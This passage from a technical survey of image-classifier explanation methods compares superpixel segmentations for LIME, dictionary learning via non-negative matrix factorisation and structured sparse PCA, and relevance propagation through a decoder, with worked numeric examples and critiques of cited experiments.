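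The Naples group's objection to taking features from the classifier also applies to NAS, as does the reply that such features can reveal distinctions a person would miss. When NAS uses k-means, two runs on the same picture can give different boundaries because k-means starts from random points. Hierarchical clustering always gives the same result but takes much longer. Even the k-means version took about 16 milliseconds per picture, compared with 2.6 for SLIC, although both are fast enough for most purposes.

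### What changes when only the segmentation changes

To find out how much the regions matter, researchers keep the classifier, the pictures and the scoring method the same and change only the segmentation. In an early example, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), Schallner, Rabold and colleagues ran LIME on biological images with four segmentation algorithms and compared the highlighted areas with those a person had marked as relevant. The highlighted areas varied strongly between algorithms. Quickshift matched the person's marks least, and Compact-Watershed, which grows regions outwards from a set of starting points until they meet at edges, matched them best. However, agreement with a person doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because the classifier may have used something the person wouldn't have marked.

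Knab and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly. They explained the labels that a network called EfficientNetB4 gave to 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They adjusted all five segmentation methods to give similar numbers of regions, about 21 per picture, and highlighted at most three regions in each explanation. They then removed the highlighted regions and counted how often the label changed, and did the reverse by keeping only those regions and counting how often the label survived. In addition, 87 people recruited online rated explanations of 20 of the pictures from 1 to 5. With standard LIME, the results were:

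| Segmentation | Label changed when regions removed (of 100) | Label kept with regions alone (of 100) | Size of explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 72 | 77 | 0.17 | 4.16 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.12 | 2.59 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 0.12 | 3.25 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.15 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 0.12 | 1.99 |

Changing the segmentation moved the first count from 33 to 72, while replacing standard LIME with any of three improved versions proposed by other researchers moved it by at most two. For these pictures, at least, the choice of regions mattered far more than the version of LIME.

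SAM's advantage is less clear than it appears in the first column. Its explanations were the largest, and removing more of a picture is more likely to change the label. When only the highlighted regions remained, SAM came second to Watershed. Another test removed regions one at a time and measured how quickly the network lost confidence. SAM did worse than SLIC and Watershed in that test with standard LIME, but beat both with the improved versions. The gap also depends on the classifier. For the ConvNeXt network, removing the highlighted regions changed 67 labels with SAM and 64 with SLIC. The ratings show that people liked explanations made of whole objects, but don't show whether those explanations helped them understand the classifier better.

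In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on scanned pages. Their classifier sorts documents into 16 types, and they explained its decisions on invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confuses. They compared Quickshift and SLIC with rectangular grids and with boxes that text-recognition software drew around the text.

LIME alters the image at random, so two runs on the same page can rank the regions differently. Telnoff and colleagues measured the agreement between runs with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. The correlation was 0.43 for Quickshift, 0.79 for SLIC, 0.93 for the text boxes and 0.98 for a plain four-by-four grid. The grid ignores what is on the page, so its high score probably comes from having only 16 regions to rank. When the researchers combined text boxes with finer and finer grids,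 the correlation fell to 0.62, lower than for SLIC.

The text boxes did best at finding regions that mattered. When the researchers restored regions to a blacked-out page in order of relevance, the classifier's confidence recovered fastest with the boxes, which scored 0.76 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for SLIC and 0.08 for Quickshift. (They also tested removing regions, but the paper's text and table give different values for some of those scores.) Adding the rest of the page as one more region cut the boxes' score to 0.18, probably because the version with boxes alone never blacks out the background, so the classifier has more information from the start. The boxes alone also don't cover the whole page, so if the classifier responded to the margins or a logo outside every box, the explanation would have no region for it.

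Many of the documents in this study carry identification codes that differ by document type, and earlier research had found that classifiers use these codes as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand. On 15 of them, the version with text boxes ranked the code as the most relevant region. SLIC ranked the code among its top five regions on only 5 of those 15 pages, and on the other 10 the code's average rank was about 39. A user who saw the SLIC explanations would probably have missed the shortcut. However, the researchers selected the 15 pages because the text boxes had found the code there, so the comparison doesn't show how often SLIC found a code that the boxes missed.

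They attribute the failure to SLIC's regions, which they say are too coarse and mix the code with blank paper. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because blacking out a region that contains the code also removes the code. LIME's simple model also fitted the classifier poorly with SLIC, so the ranks of individual regions may be largely noise. It accounted for only about 22 per cent of the variation in the classifier's output, compared with 56 per cent with the text boxes.

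The choice of regions also matters for methods that don't use LIME. A quick way to score regions, which Cao and colleagues also use, is to average a heat map over each one. Boubekki and colleagues did this on 1,000 pictures with SLIC and NAS regions, then removed pixels or regions, starting with the least relevant. A good ranking should keep the class score high for as long as possible. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the result rose from 25 per cent with single pixels to 69 with SLIC regions and 61 with NAS regions. The large gain with both kinds of region shows that the result depends heavily on removing connected areas rather than scattered pixels.

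They also tested how well the averaged maps located birds in photographs. They measured the share of pictures in which a box drawn around the highlighted area overlapped the true box by at least 70 per cent. For the heat-map method Grad-CAM++ and the network ResNet18, the share was 10 per cent without regions, 11 with SLIC and 31 with NAS. They claim an improvement for every method and network, but their appendix shows that NAS lowered the share from 45 to 37 per cent for layer-wise relevance propagation and the network VGG16. Locating the bird is only an indirect test, since a classifier may rely on one part of the bird or on the water behind it.

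### Choosing the regions and reading the result

The number of regions is usually the first thing to decide. With few regions, the scores are stable, but one region may combine several things. More regions give finer detail but make the scores harder to estimate, because each added region doubles the number of ways to keep some regions and remove the others. With 21 regions there are about two million ways, of which Knab and colleagues tried 256 per explanation. Telnoff and colleagues found that agreement between runs improved with more samples, up to the 8,000 they tried, and that finer segmentations needed more samples. Users can check for this problem by running the method several times. If the ranking changes, using fewer regions or more samples should make it more stable.

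When a region mixes an object with its background, such as a fox's ear with a patch of snow, both get a single score, and a high score doesn't show which of them the classifier responded to. Splitting the region and scoring again can show this, and a hierarchy makes the split easy to follow. Repeating the explanation with a different segmentation algorithm is another check. If the ear ranks high under both SLIC and SAM, the result is less likely to depend on where one algorithm drew its boundaries. For specialised images, the regions should follow the structure of the material, as the text boxes do.

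No choice of regions can separate colour from texture or outline, because removing a patch of fur removes all three at once. Properties of the whole picture are even harder to isolate with regions. Suppose a classifier's score is the average brightness of a four-pixel picture, (3, 1, 2, 4), which is 2.5. The first region, (3, 1, 0, 0), contributes 1.0 and the second, (0, 0, 2, 4), contributes 1.5. The explanation will highlight the right half of the picture, although the score does not depend on position.

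Explaining a label by such properties requires a different kind of decoder, such as the neural network in the 2022 paper. Apicella and colleagues trained it on photographs of faces, each described by ten numbers. The most relevant numbers seemed to control properties such as hair length and style, although changing one number could alter the whole picture.

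## Learning a dictionary of image parts

Regions come from the picture being explained, but a program learns a dictionary in advance from a large collection of other pictures. The aim is a limited set of atoms that can be added together in different amounts to rebuild every picture in the collection.

### The learning problem

Write each training picture as a column of numbers and place the columns side by side. With d pixels per picture and n pictures, this gives a table X with d rows and n columns. The program has to find two smaller tables whose product is close to X:

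X ≈ VH

V has d rows and k columns, and each column is an atom. H has k rows and n columns, and each column is the code of one picture. For a single picture, this is the earlier formula **x** = V**u** + **r**, where the code **u** is one column of H.

In their 2020 dictionary paper, Apicella and colleagues write the full problem as follows:

minimise ‖X − VH‖² + γ₁ Σᵢ Ω_V(**v**ᵢ) over V and H,

subject to Ω_H(**h**ⱼ) < γ₂ for every picture j.

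- ‖X − VH‖² is the squared error, added up over all pixels of all pictures.
- Ω_V(**v**ᵢ) is a penalty on atom i, which grows as the atom covers more of the picture.
- γ₁ sets how much the penalty counts against the error.
- Ω_H(**h**ⱼ) measures how many atoms the code of picture j uses, and γ₂ is the upper limit.

The two sparsity terms are needed because useless atoms can easily give a low error. If k equals the number of pixels, each atom can be a single pixel. This gives zero error and the sparsest possible atoms, but the explanations are low-level. If k equals the number of training pictures, each atom can be a whole picture. The error is again zero and the codes are as sparse as possible, but the atoms are prototypes. A dictionary of parts lies between these extremes, and the settings determine where.

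### Coding one picture

Once the program has learned V, it codes a new picture by solving the same problem for the code alone, with the atoms fixed. Take the atoms (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) and the picture (1, 1, 0, 0.5). These atoms don't overlap, so the best weight for each is the average brightness of the pixels it covers, which is 1 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The code is (1, 0.25), and the reconstruction is

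1 × (1, 1, 0, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 0, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 0.25, 0.25).

The residual is (0, 0, −0.25, 0.25), and the squared error is 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. The code describes the left half of the picture exactly. It shows that the right half is dim, but not that only one of its two pixels is lit.

When atoms overlap, the program has to find all the weights together. Suppose the dictionary also contains (0, 0, 0, 1). The best code is now (1, 0, 0.5), which rebuilds the picture exactly. The second atom's weight has fallen from 0.25 to 0, although the picture hasn't changed. An atom's weight therefore depends on which other atoms are in the dictionary, so it doesn't measure how much of that atom's pattern is in the picture.

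### Searching for the atoms

Finding the best codes for fixed atoms is a convex problem, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best possible. Finding the best atoms for fixed codes is also convex, but finding both at once is not. Programs therefore start from random numbers and alternate between updating the codes and updating the atoms, and different starting points can lead to different dictionaries.

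Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed a simple rule for these updates that multiplies each weight by a ratio. The numerator measures how well the atom matches the picture, and the denominator how well it matches the current reconstruction. In the first example above, suppose the code starts at (0.5, 0.5), so that every pixel of the reconstruction is 0.5. The first atom scores 1 + 1 = 2 against the picture and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 against the reconstruction, so its weight doubles to 1. The second scores 0.5 against the picture and 1 against the reconstruction, so its weight halves to 0.25. These weights are already the best code. With overlapping atoms the program needs many rounds, and it updates the atoms by a corresponding rule. Lee and Seung proved that the error never rises from one round to the next, but this doesn't guarantee that the program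 finds the best dictionary.

### Why forbidding subtraction tends to give parts

Multiplying a positive number by a positive ratio keeps it positive, so the rule suits non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a version of the problem in which no entry of V or H can be negative.

A small example has three pictures, (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1), and a dictionary of two atoms. If the program may subtract, the atoms (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) rebuild all three pictures exactly. Both atoms cover the whole picture, and rebuilding either of the first two pictures requires one atom to cancel part of the other. Without subtraction, the only dictionary that gives zero error consists of the two parts, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), apart from changes in the order or brightness of the atoms. An atom that is too large leaves light where the picture is dark, and no other atom can remove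 it.

The result changes if no pixel is ever completely dark. Take the pictures (3, 3, 1, 1), (1, 1, 3, 3) and (2, 2, 2, 2). The two parts still rebuild them exactly, but so do the first two pictures used as atoms, since the third picture is half of one plus half of the other. Donoho and Stodden proved in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* that if every pixel of every picture is above some positive value, many different non-negative dictionaries fit equally well. The digits on a black background that the Naples group used are therefore easier for NMF than ordinary photographs, which have few fully black areas.

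Donoho and Stodden also gave conditions that guarantee the correct parts:

1. Every picture is a sum of parts, each in one of several positions.
2. Every part in every position has at least one pixel that no other part or position lights up.
3. The collection contains every combination of positions.

They tested the theory on 256 drawings of a swimmer, a stick figure with a fixed torso and four limbs that can each take four positions. NMF recovered all 16 combinations of limb and position as separate atoms. It didn't recover the torso as a part, and faint copies of it appeared in several limb atoms. The torso breaks the first condition because it appears in the same position in every drawing, so the data don't determine which atoms it should belong to. A feature present in every photograph of a collection, such as a studio background, could contaminate the atoms in the same way.

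Real pictures seldom meet these conditions, and the results are mixed. In *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (2004), Hoyer ran NMF on two collections of face photographs. He got atoms for parts such as the eyes, nose and mouth from one collection, as Lee and Seung had, but whole faces from the other. Earlier researchers had attributed the difference mainly to how carefully the faces were aligned by hand.

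### Measuring and enforcing sparsity

Forbidding subtraction often produces sparse atoms as a side effect, but it gives the user no control over how sparse they are. Hoyer added that control. He first defined the sparsity of a list **v** of m numbers as

sparsity(**v**) = (√m − ‖**v**‖₁ / ‖**v**‖₂) / (√m − 1),

where ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the entries, ignoring any minus signs, and ‖**v**‖₂ is the length of the list, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if a single entry is non-zero and 0 if all entries are equal. Some values for lists of four numbers are:

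| List | Sparsity |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (10, 1, 1, 1) | 0.72 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.59 |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.59 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 |

The measure is still in use. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) adopts it because multiplying the whole list by a constant doesn't change the result, but notes that it is "arguably measuring skewness, rather than sparsity". As the second row of the table shows, the list (10, 1, 1, 1) counts as sparser than (1, 1, 0, 0) even though it has no zeros. The third and fourth rows show that the measure also ignores whether the bright pixels are next to each other, which is a weakness for pictures.

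To enforce a chosen sparsity, Hoyer's program takes a small step that lowers the error, then replaces each atom with the nearest non-negative list that has the required sparsity. This replacement is called a projection. Because the length of the atom stays the same, a chosen sparsity amounts to a chosen sum. Take the atom (5, 3, 1, 1), which has a sum of 10, a length of 6 and a sparsity of 0.33. For a sparsity of 0.67, the sum has to fall to 8. The projection works as follows:

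1. Subtract the same amount from every entry to get the right sum. This gives (4.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is now too short.
2. Move all entries away from their average, 2, until the length is 6 again. This gives about (5.37, 2.67, −0.02, −0.02).
3. Set the negative entries to zero and repeat the first two steps with the remaining entries. This gives about (5.41, 2.59, 0, 0).

The two faint pixels are gone and the brightest is now brighter. In Hoyer's tests, the projection never took more than ten rounds, even for lists of 10,000 numbers.

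A user can apply the limit to the atoms, the codes or both. Hoyer gives the example of a doctor looking for patterns of disease. Most diseases are rare, so the codes should be sparse, but one disease can cause many symptoms, so the limit shouldn't apply to the atoms. For pictures, he thought it might make sense to limit both.

In his experiments with well-aligned faces, he got parts of faces when he set the sparsity of the atoms to 0.8 and left the codes free. When he instead constrained only the codes, also to 0.8, he got whole faces, because each atom then had to account for more of the picture. On the poorly aligned faces, where plain NMF had failed, raising the sparsity of the atoms also produced parts. So sparse codes alone can lead back to prototypes, even though they seem suited to short explanations.

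Hoyer's limit on the codes also differs from the one in the problem that Apicella and colleagues state. Their limit applies to each column of H, so every picture must use few atoms, while Hoyer's applies to each row, so every atom must appear strongly in few pictures. Every row can be sparse even when one picture's code isn't, for example if an unusual picture uses all the atoms and each atom occurs almost nowhere else. To keep a particular explanation short, a program has to limit the code again when it explains the picture, as the Naples method does.

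### Making atoms hold together

Hoyer's measure ignores position, so a compact patch gets the same score as the same pixels scattered across the image. *Structured Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Jenatton, Obozinski and Bach, 2009) replaced the penalty with one that depends on where the pixels are. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of data, and these usually involve every pixel. The structured version favours patterns that cover one compact area.

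The penalty uses overlapping groups of pixels. In a row of four pixels, the groups are the stretches that begin at either end:

{1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}.

For each group, the program computes the length of the part of the atom inside it, and the penalty is the sum of these lengths:

Ω(**v**) = Σ_G ‖**v**_G‖₂

The full version also gives each pixel in a group its own weight, which this example omits. For the atom (1, 1, 0, 0), the six lengths are 1, 1.41, 1.41, 0, 0 and 1, for a total of 4.83. The atom (0, 1, 1, 0) has the same total. For (1, 0, 0, 1), every group contains one lit pixel, so the penalty is 6. Hoyer's measure gives all three atoms the same sparsity, but this penalty is lower for the two whose lit pixels touch.

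In an image, the groups are all the areas on one side of a vertical or horizontal line. The penalty tends to set whole groups to zero, which removes areas from the four sides and leaves a rectangle. Jenatton and colleagues added groups bounded by diagonal lines, which allow other compact shapes. In their first trials the atoms still weren't sparse enough, so they changed the formula to penalize small values more heavily.

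The test used photographs of 100 people, with 14 clear pictures of each person and 12 in which sunglasses or a scarf hid part of the face. With 36 atoms, NMF produced scattered patterns, while the structured method produced compact areas, some of which matched the mouth and eyes. Other atoms formed symmetrical pairs that captured light from the left or right. These atoms are compact and describe a real property of the pictures, but a user who expects parts of a face may misread them.

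They then learned dictionaries from the clear pictures and used the codes to identify people in the partly hidden ones. The structured dictionary did best, and a sparse version of PCA without the groups did poorly. This makes sense because a scarf changes only the weights of the compact atoms it covers, but can change the weight of any atom that stretches across the face. The experiment measured recognition and didn't test whether people could understand the atoms.

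The original method also allows negative values, so its atoms can cancel each other. Jenatton and colleagues say this would be easy to prevent by setting negative values to zero at each update.

In their 2020 paper on computing relevance, Apicella and colleagues used structured sparse PCA for JAFFE, a collection of photographs of facial expressions. Their network, trained on these photographs, recognised emotions with 94 per cent accuracy. For faces labelled "surprise", the atoms with the highest relevance showed details such as the open mouth and the eyes. JAFFE suits a dictionary because every picture shows a face from the front, so a mouth is always in roughly the same place.

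### The dictionaries for digits and clothing

In their dictionary paper, Apicella and colleagues applied Hoyer's method to two collections of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing and shoes. Each collection has ten classes, and the group trained its classifier on 50,000 images from each.

**Number of atoms.** The group chose 200 atoms. In their PCA, at least 100 principal components were needed to account for more than 95 per cent of the variance, a measure of how much the pictures differ from their average. PCA gives the smallest possible squared error for a given number of patterns, so a dictionary that can only add patterns, not subtract them, should need more. Choosing 200 left a margin, but the paper gives no further reason for doubling the number.

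**Sparsity.** The group built dictionaries with sparsity values between 0.6 and 0.8 and kept those that balanced sparsity and reconstruction error well. By Hoyer's formula, an atom whose non-zero pixels are all equally bright has about 139 non-zero pixels out of 784 at a sparsity of 0.6, and about 41 at 0.8. A shirt that fills 400 pixels would need about ten atoms of the smaller size, so the five atoms in the group's figures could cover only about half of it.

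For comparison, the group built a dictionary with a sparsity of only 0.1, and no weight in its codes stood out. Overlap between the atoms may explain this. By the sparsity formula, an atom with this sparsity and equally bright pixels would cover about 640 of the 784 pixels, and any two such atoms would share at least 496. Each picture is then a blend of many faint atoms that cover nearly the same area. The group compared 0.1 only with sparsities from 0.6 to 0.8, so the results don't show at what point between 0.1 and 0.6 the atoms become useful.

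The group then removed near-duplicates by reducing each dictionary from 200 atoms to 25 with k-medoids. This algorithm sorts the atoms into 25 clusters and picks one existing atom to represent each, which avoids the blur that averaging would cause. The group had considered adding a term to the learning problem to keep atoms different from each other, but expected it to need too much computation.

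To check the result, the paper explained ten random pictures with both the full and the reduced dictionary and measured the average distance between the atoms in each explanation. The distance rose from 2.3 ± 0.1 to 2.8 ± 0.2. We would expect an increase from an algorithm that picks representatives of separate clusters, and the number alone doesn't show whether a person would still see duplicates. Pixel-by-pixel distance is also an imperfect guide to similarity. The atoms (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) show the same dot one pixel apart, yet they are as far from each other as either is from a dot at the other end of the row. The reduced dictionary could therefore still contain two copies of a thin pen stroke, one slightly to the right of the other.

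The reduction also makes the reconstruction less accurate. If at least 100 principal components are needed for 95 per cent of the variance, no dictionary of 25 atoms can reach that figure. The remaining 25 had also been learned as part of a set of 200, and the group did not relearn them after removing the others. The last step therefore made the atoms more varied but increased the reconstruction error, although a low error was the group's first requirement.

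The atoms in the explanations were mostly recognisable. For a 4 they showed a horizontal and a vertical stroke, for a 9 a loop at the top and a diagonal line, and for a pair of trousers the two legs and the waist. The group chose and described these examples itself. The atoms' weights in these examples came from Explanation Maximization, a procedure that uses both the image and the classifier's outputs.

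### Larger pictures

An MNIST picture consists of 784 numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, consists of 150,528, or 192 times as many. Each atom must have as many numbers as the picture. Photographs also vary more than digits do, so a dictionary for them probably needs many more atoms.

The structured method's running time increases especially fast with image size, because part of it grows with the square of the number of pixels. Jenatton and colleagues shrank their face photographs from 165 by 120 pixels to 38 by 27 to save computation. This cut the number of pixels by a factor of 19 and that part of the running time by a factor of more than 370, but it left each eye only a few pixels wide.

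The program learns the dictionary only once, however. After that, the time it needs to explain a picture doesn't depend on how many pictures it learned from, and the time for each round of the calculation grows in proportion to the number of atoms.

Apicella and colleagues said they still wanted to test on ImageNet. In the relevance paper of the same year, they used regions to explain a classifier of ordinary photographs and used the dictionary only for the faces, because, they said, dictionary learning on large datasets can take a great deal of computation.

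Learning from small patches of a photograph instead of the whole picture keeps the atoms small. Hoyer used patches of natural scenes. Plain NMF produced round blobs, and NMF with sparse codes produced short edges and lines. These are useful for describing pictures, but they are the kind of low-level features that mid-level explanations were meant to replace.

### Parts that move or turn

An atom is a fixed pattern of pixels, so a tail on the left of the picture and the same tail on the right need different atoms. The swimmer's four limbs, with four positions each, need 4 × 4 = 16 atoms, and the guarantee of correct parts holds only if the collection contains all 4⁴ = 256 combinations. An animal with five movable parts and ten positions for each would need 50 atoms and 100,000 pictures, and more of both if it also turned its head or moved further from the camera.

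This also weakens a dictionary's main advantage over regions, which is that its features carry over from one picture to the next. If ten atoms show the same tail in ten places, a user who wants to know how often the tail mattered has to recognise all ten as tails and add up their results. Centring and scaling the pictures in advance reduces the problem, and the pictures in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and JAFFE each show one object in a standard position. With photographs of foxes in the wild, someone would first have to find the fox in each picture and crop around it, and the legs would still be in different positions from one picture to the next.

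### Which pictures to learn from

Apicella and colleagues want the dictionary's training pictures to overlap with the classifier's training pictures, except perhaps in some special fields. A dictionary learned from plain T-shirts has no atom for a printed logo, so if a classifier responds to the logo, the explanation can only list other parts, such as sleeves and collars.

A dictionary learned from the classifier's own training pictures can still miss what the classifier uses, because the learning problem contains no term for it. Minimising the squared error favours atoms that account for a lot of brightness across many pictures. Suppose that 1 per cent of 50,000 training pictures carry a small white mark of five pixels, each with a brightness of 1, and that the classifier has learned to treat the mark as a sign of one class. Leaving the mark out of the dictionary adds 500 × 5 = 2,500 to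 the squared error. If the average picture has a squared length of 100, that is only 0.05 per cent of the collection's total of 5 million. Almost any other use of an atom would lower the error by more. The dictionary could therefore rebuild the pictures very well and still leave the mark that decided the label in the residual.

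## Scoring features by passing relevance back through a decoder

The Naples group measures how much each feature in a picture's code contributed to one of the classifier's scores. Their method extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which scores pixels, to regions and atoms. It can also measure how much of the score came from the residual.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). It relies on the way a neural network computes its output. Neuron j takes the numbers xᵢ from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight wᵢⱼ, and adds up the products and a constant bⱼ, called the bias:

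zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ and zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ

It then applies a simple function to the total. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with 0.

LRP starts from the output score and works backwards. Each neuron divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its total:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

The relevance of an input is the sum of the amounts it gets from all the neurons above it.

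Take a picture of two pixels, 3 and 1, and a network without biases. One hidden neuron adds the pixels and gets 4. The other subtracts twice the second pixel from the first and gets 1. The score is half the first neuron's value plus the second neuron's value, 2 + 1 = 3. The backward calculation goes as follows:

1. The score of 3 splits into 2 for the first neuron and 1 for the second.
2. Three quarters of the first neuron's total came from the first pixel, so the pixels get 1.5 and 0.5.
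3. The second neuron's total of 1 came from contributions of 3 and −2, so the pixels get 3 and −2.

The pixels have relevances of 4.5 and −1.5, which add up to the score of 3. This property, called conservation, holds exactly only in a network without biases, because a bias takes a share of the relevance, just as an input does.

Conservation doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation. Suppose two pixels contribute 5 and −2 to a score of 3. A rule that splits the score in proportion to the contributions' absolute values gives 2.14 and 0.86. These add up to 3, but the second pixel seems to support the class, although it lowered the score. Bach and colleagues give a similar counterexample, and they define LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy.

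The basic rule also gives extreme values when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 10 and −9.9, its total is 0.1 and the inputs get relevances of 100 and −99. The epsilon rule reduces this effect by moving the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε. With ε = 0.1, the inputs get 50 and −49.5, but half of the relevance disappears.

### The alpha-beta rule

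Another way to avoid small denominators is to divide the positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

Here zⱼ⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions to neuron j, including the bias if it is positive, and zⱼ⁻ is the sum of the negative ones. Bach and colleagues wrote the formula with a plus sign and α + β = 1. The version above, which *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses, is now more common. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) recommends α = 2 and β = 1 because these values produce sharp heat maps. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule uses only the positive contributions.

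In the two-pixel example, setting α = 1 and β = 0 sends all of the second hidden neuron's relevance to the first pixel. The pixels then have relevances of 2.5 and 0.5 instead of 4.5 and −1.5. The second pixel's relevance is positive even though making that pixel brighter would lower the score.

The gamma rule lies between these two. It strengthens the positive weights by a factor γ that the user chooses. With γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the alpha-beta rule with β = 0. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) lists this convergence as a known result.

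### Putting the decoder in front of the classifier

A dictionary decoder is also a layer of neurons. Its inputs are the entries of the code, its outputs are the pixels, and the weights from entry i to the pixels are the values of atom i. LRP can therefore continue from the pixels to the code. In the 2020 relevance paper, Apicella and colleagues call this method Middle-Level Feature Relevance (MLFR). The 2022 version, General MLF Explanations (GMLF), accepts any encoder and decoder, and any scoring method that works on both the decoder and the classifier. Its steps are:

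1. Encode the picture **x** as a code **u**.
2. Decode the code and subtract the result from the picture to get the residual, **r** = **x** − D(**u**).
3. Add **r** to the decoder's output as a bias, so that the output is exactly **x**.
4. Connect this output to the classifier M. The combined network M(D(**u**) + **r**) takes a code and returns class scores.
5. Choose a score and pass its relevance back through the classifier to the pixels.
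6. Continue through the decoder to the entries of the code.
7. Show the features with the highest relevance.

Without step 3, the classifier would receive the reconstruction instead of the picture. In 2020 the group stored the residual in the biases of the decoder's output neurons. In 2022 Apicella and colleagues used a separate layer with weights of 0 and biases equal to **r**, so it outputs the residual whatever the code is. Both methods give the classifier the same input.

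Where atoms overlap, each receives a share of the pixel's relevance proportional to the brightness it supplied. If two atoms supply 6 and 2 of a pixel's brightness of 8, and the pixel's relevance is 0.4, the atoms get 0.3 and 0.1. The classifier received only the total of 8, so this division comes from the dictionary, not the classifier.

The basic rule has a shortcut. As Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) point out in *When Explanations Lie*, in a network made only of weighted sums, ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values), it gives each pixel its brightness multiplied by the gradient. The gradient gⱼ is the rate at which the score changes as pixel j gets brighter. The relevance of atom i is then

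uᵢ Σⱼ vⱼᵢ gⱼ,

where vⱼᵢ is the value of atom i at pixel j, and the relevance of the residual is Σⱼ rⱼgⱼ. A pixel that is exactly 0 is an exception, since LRP gives it no relevance to pass on, so both sums should leave it out.

### Region scores are sums of pixel scores

With regions, every entry of the code is 1, and each pixel gets all its brightness from one region. Under the basic rule it therefore passes all its relevance to that region. If the pixel relevances are (0.5, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2) and each region covers two pixels, the region scores are

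0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

You could get the same scores without a decoder by adding up the relevance in each region of an LRP heat map. The decoder is more useful for dictionaries, where several atoms can share a pixel.

This affects how much evidence the group's examples provide. The 2020 paper reports that both MLFR and ordinary LRP highlighted the dog's face in a photograph of a Bedlington terrier with several people. The paper doesn't name the rule it used, but if it was the basic rule, the arithmetic guaranteed this agreement, so it isn't separate evidence for the explanation.

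Summing relevance over pixels also favours large regions. Suppose a region of sky has 20,000 pixels with an average relevance of 0.00001, and a beak has 300 pixels with an average of 0.0005. The sky scores 0.20 and the beak 0.15, although the beak's pixels are on average 50 times as relevant. In the 2021 workshop paper, the sky ranked second for both a pelican and the flamingo. Apicella and colleagues take this to mean that the sky had a great influence on the classification, but a small amount of relevance over a large area would give the same ranking. Averaging instead favours small regions with a few strong pixels. The sum measures how much of the score a region accounts for, and the average shows where relevance is concentrated, so it helps to report both.

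Positive and negative relevance can also cancel within a region. A region with pixel relevances of 0.5 and −0.5 scores 0, the same as a region whose pixels all have zero relevance. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately would distinguish the two.

Using the alpha-beta rule in the decoder can change these sums. If all pixel values are positive, α = 1 and β = 0 leave the region scores at 0.4 and 0.3, while α = 2 and β = 1 double them to 0.8 and 0.6. The scores double because, with these values, the rule conserves relevance only when a neuron has both positive and negative contributions, and a pixel in the region decoder has a single positive one. The ranking stays the same, but the scores no longer add up to the classifier's output.

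Negative pixel values cause a more serious problem. VGG16, the network in the group's experiments with regions, normally takes colour values with the average colour subtracted, so dark pixels are negative. With α = 1 and β = 0, the decoder discards the relevance of these pixels. If only the first of the four pixels is negative, the region scores become −0.1 and 0.3, and the ranking reverses. With α = 2 and β = 1, the decoder instead changes the sign of the first pixel's relevance, and the scores are −0.7 and 0.6.

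The 2022 paper uses the alpha-beta rule but doesn't give its values for α and β, so readers can't tell whether this problem affected its examples. Using the basic rule in the decoder avoids the problem, whatever rule the classifier needs.

### How much of the decision the residual accounts for

For a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the score divides exactly into a part for each atom and a part for the residual:

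**w**·**x** = Σᵢ uᵢ(**w**·**v**ᵢ) + **w**·**r**

Take a classifier with weights (0.5, 0.5, 2) and the image (4, 2, 1). Its score is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. The dictionary has the atoms (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The code (2, 1) would rebuild the image exactly, but suppose that a limit on the size of the code rules it out and the program returns (2, 0.5). The reconstruction is then (4, 2, 0.5), and the residual is (0, 0, 0.5). The relevance divides as follows:

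| Pixel | Relevance | To the first atom | To the second atom | To the residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The atoms leave 20 per cent of the score unexplained, although the squared reconstruction error is only 1.2 per cent of the image's squared length (0.25 out of 21). The percentages differ because the reconstruction error weights all pixels equally, while the classifier gives the third pixel four times the weight of the others.

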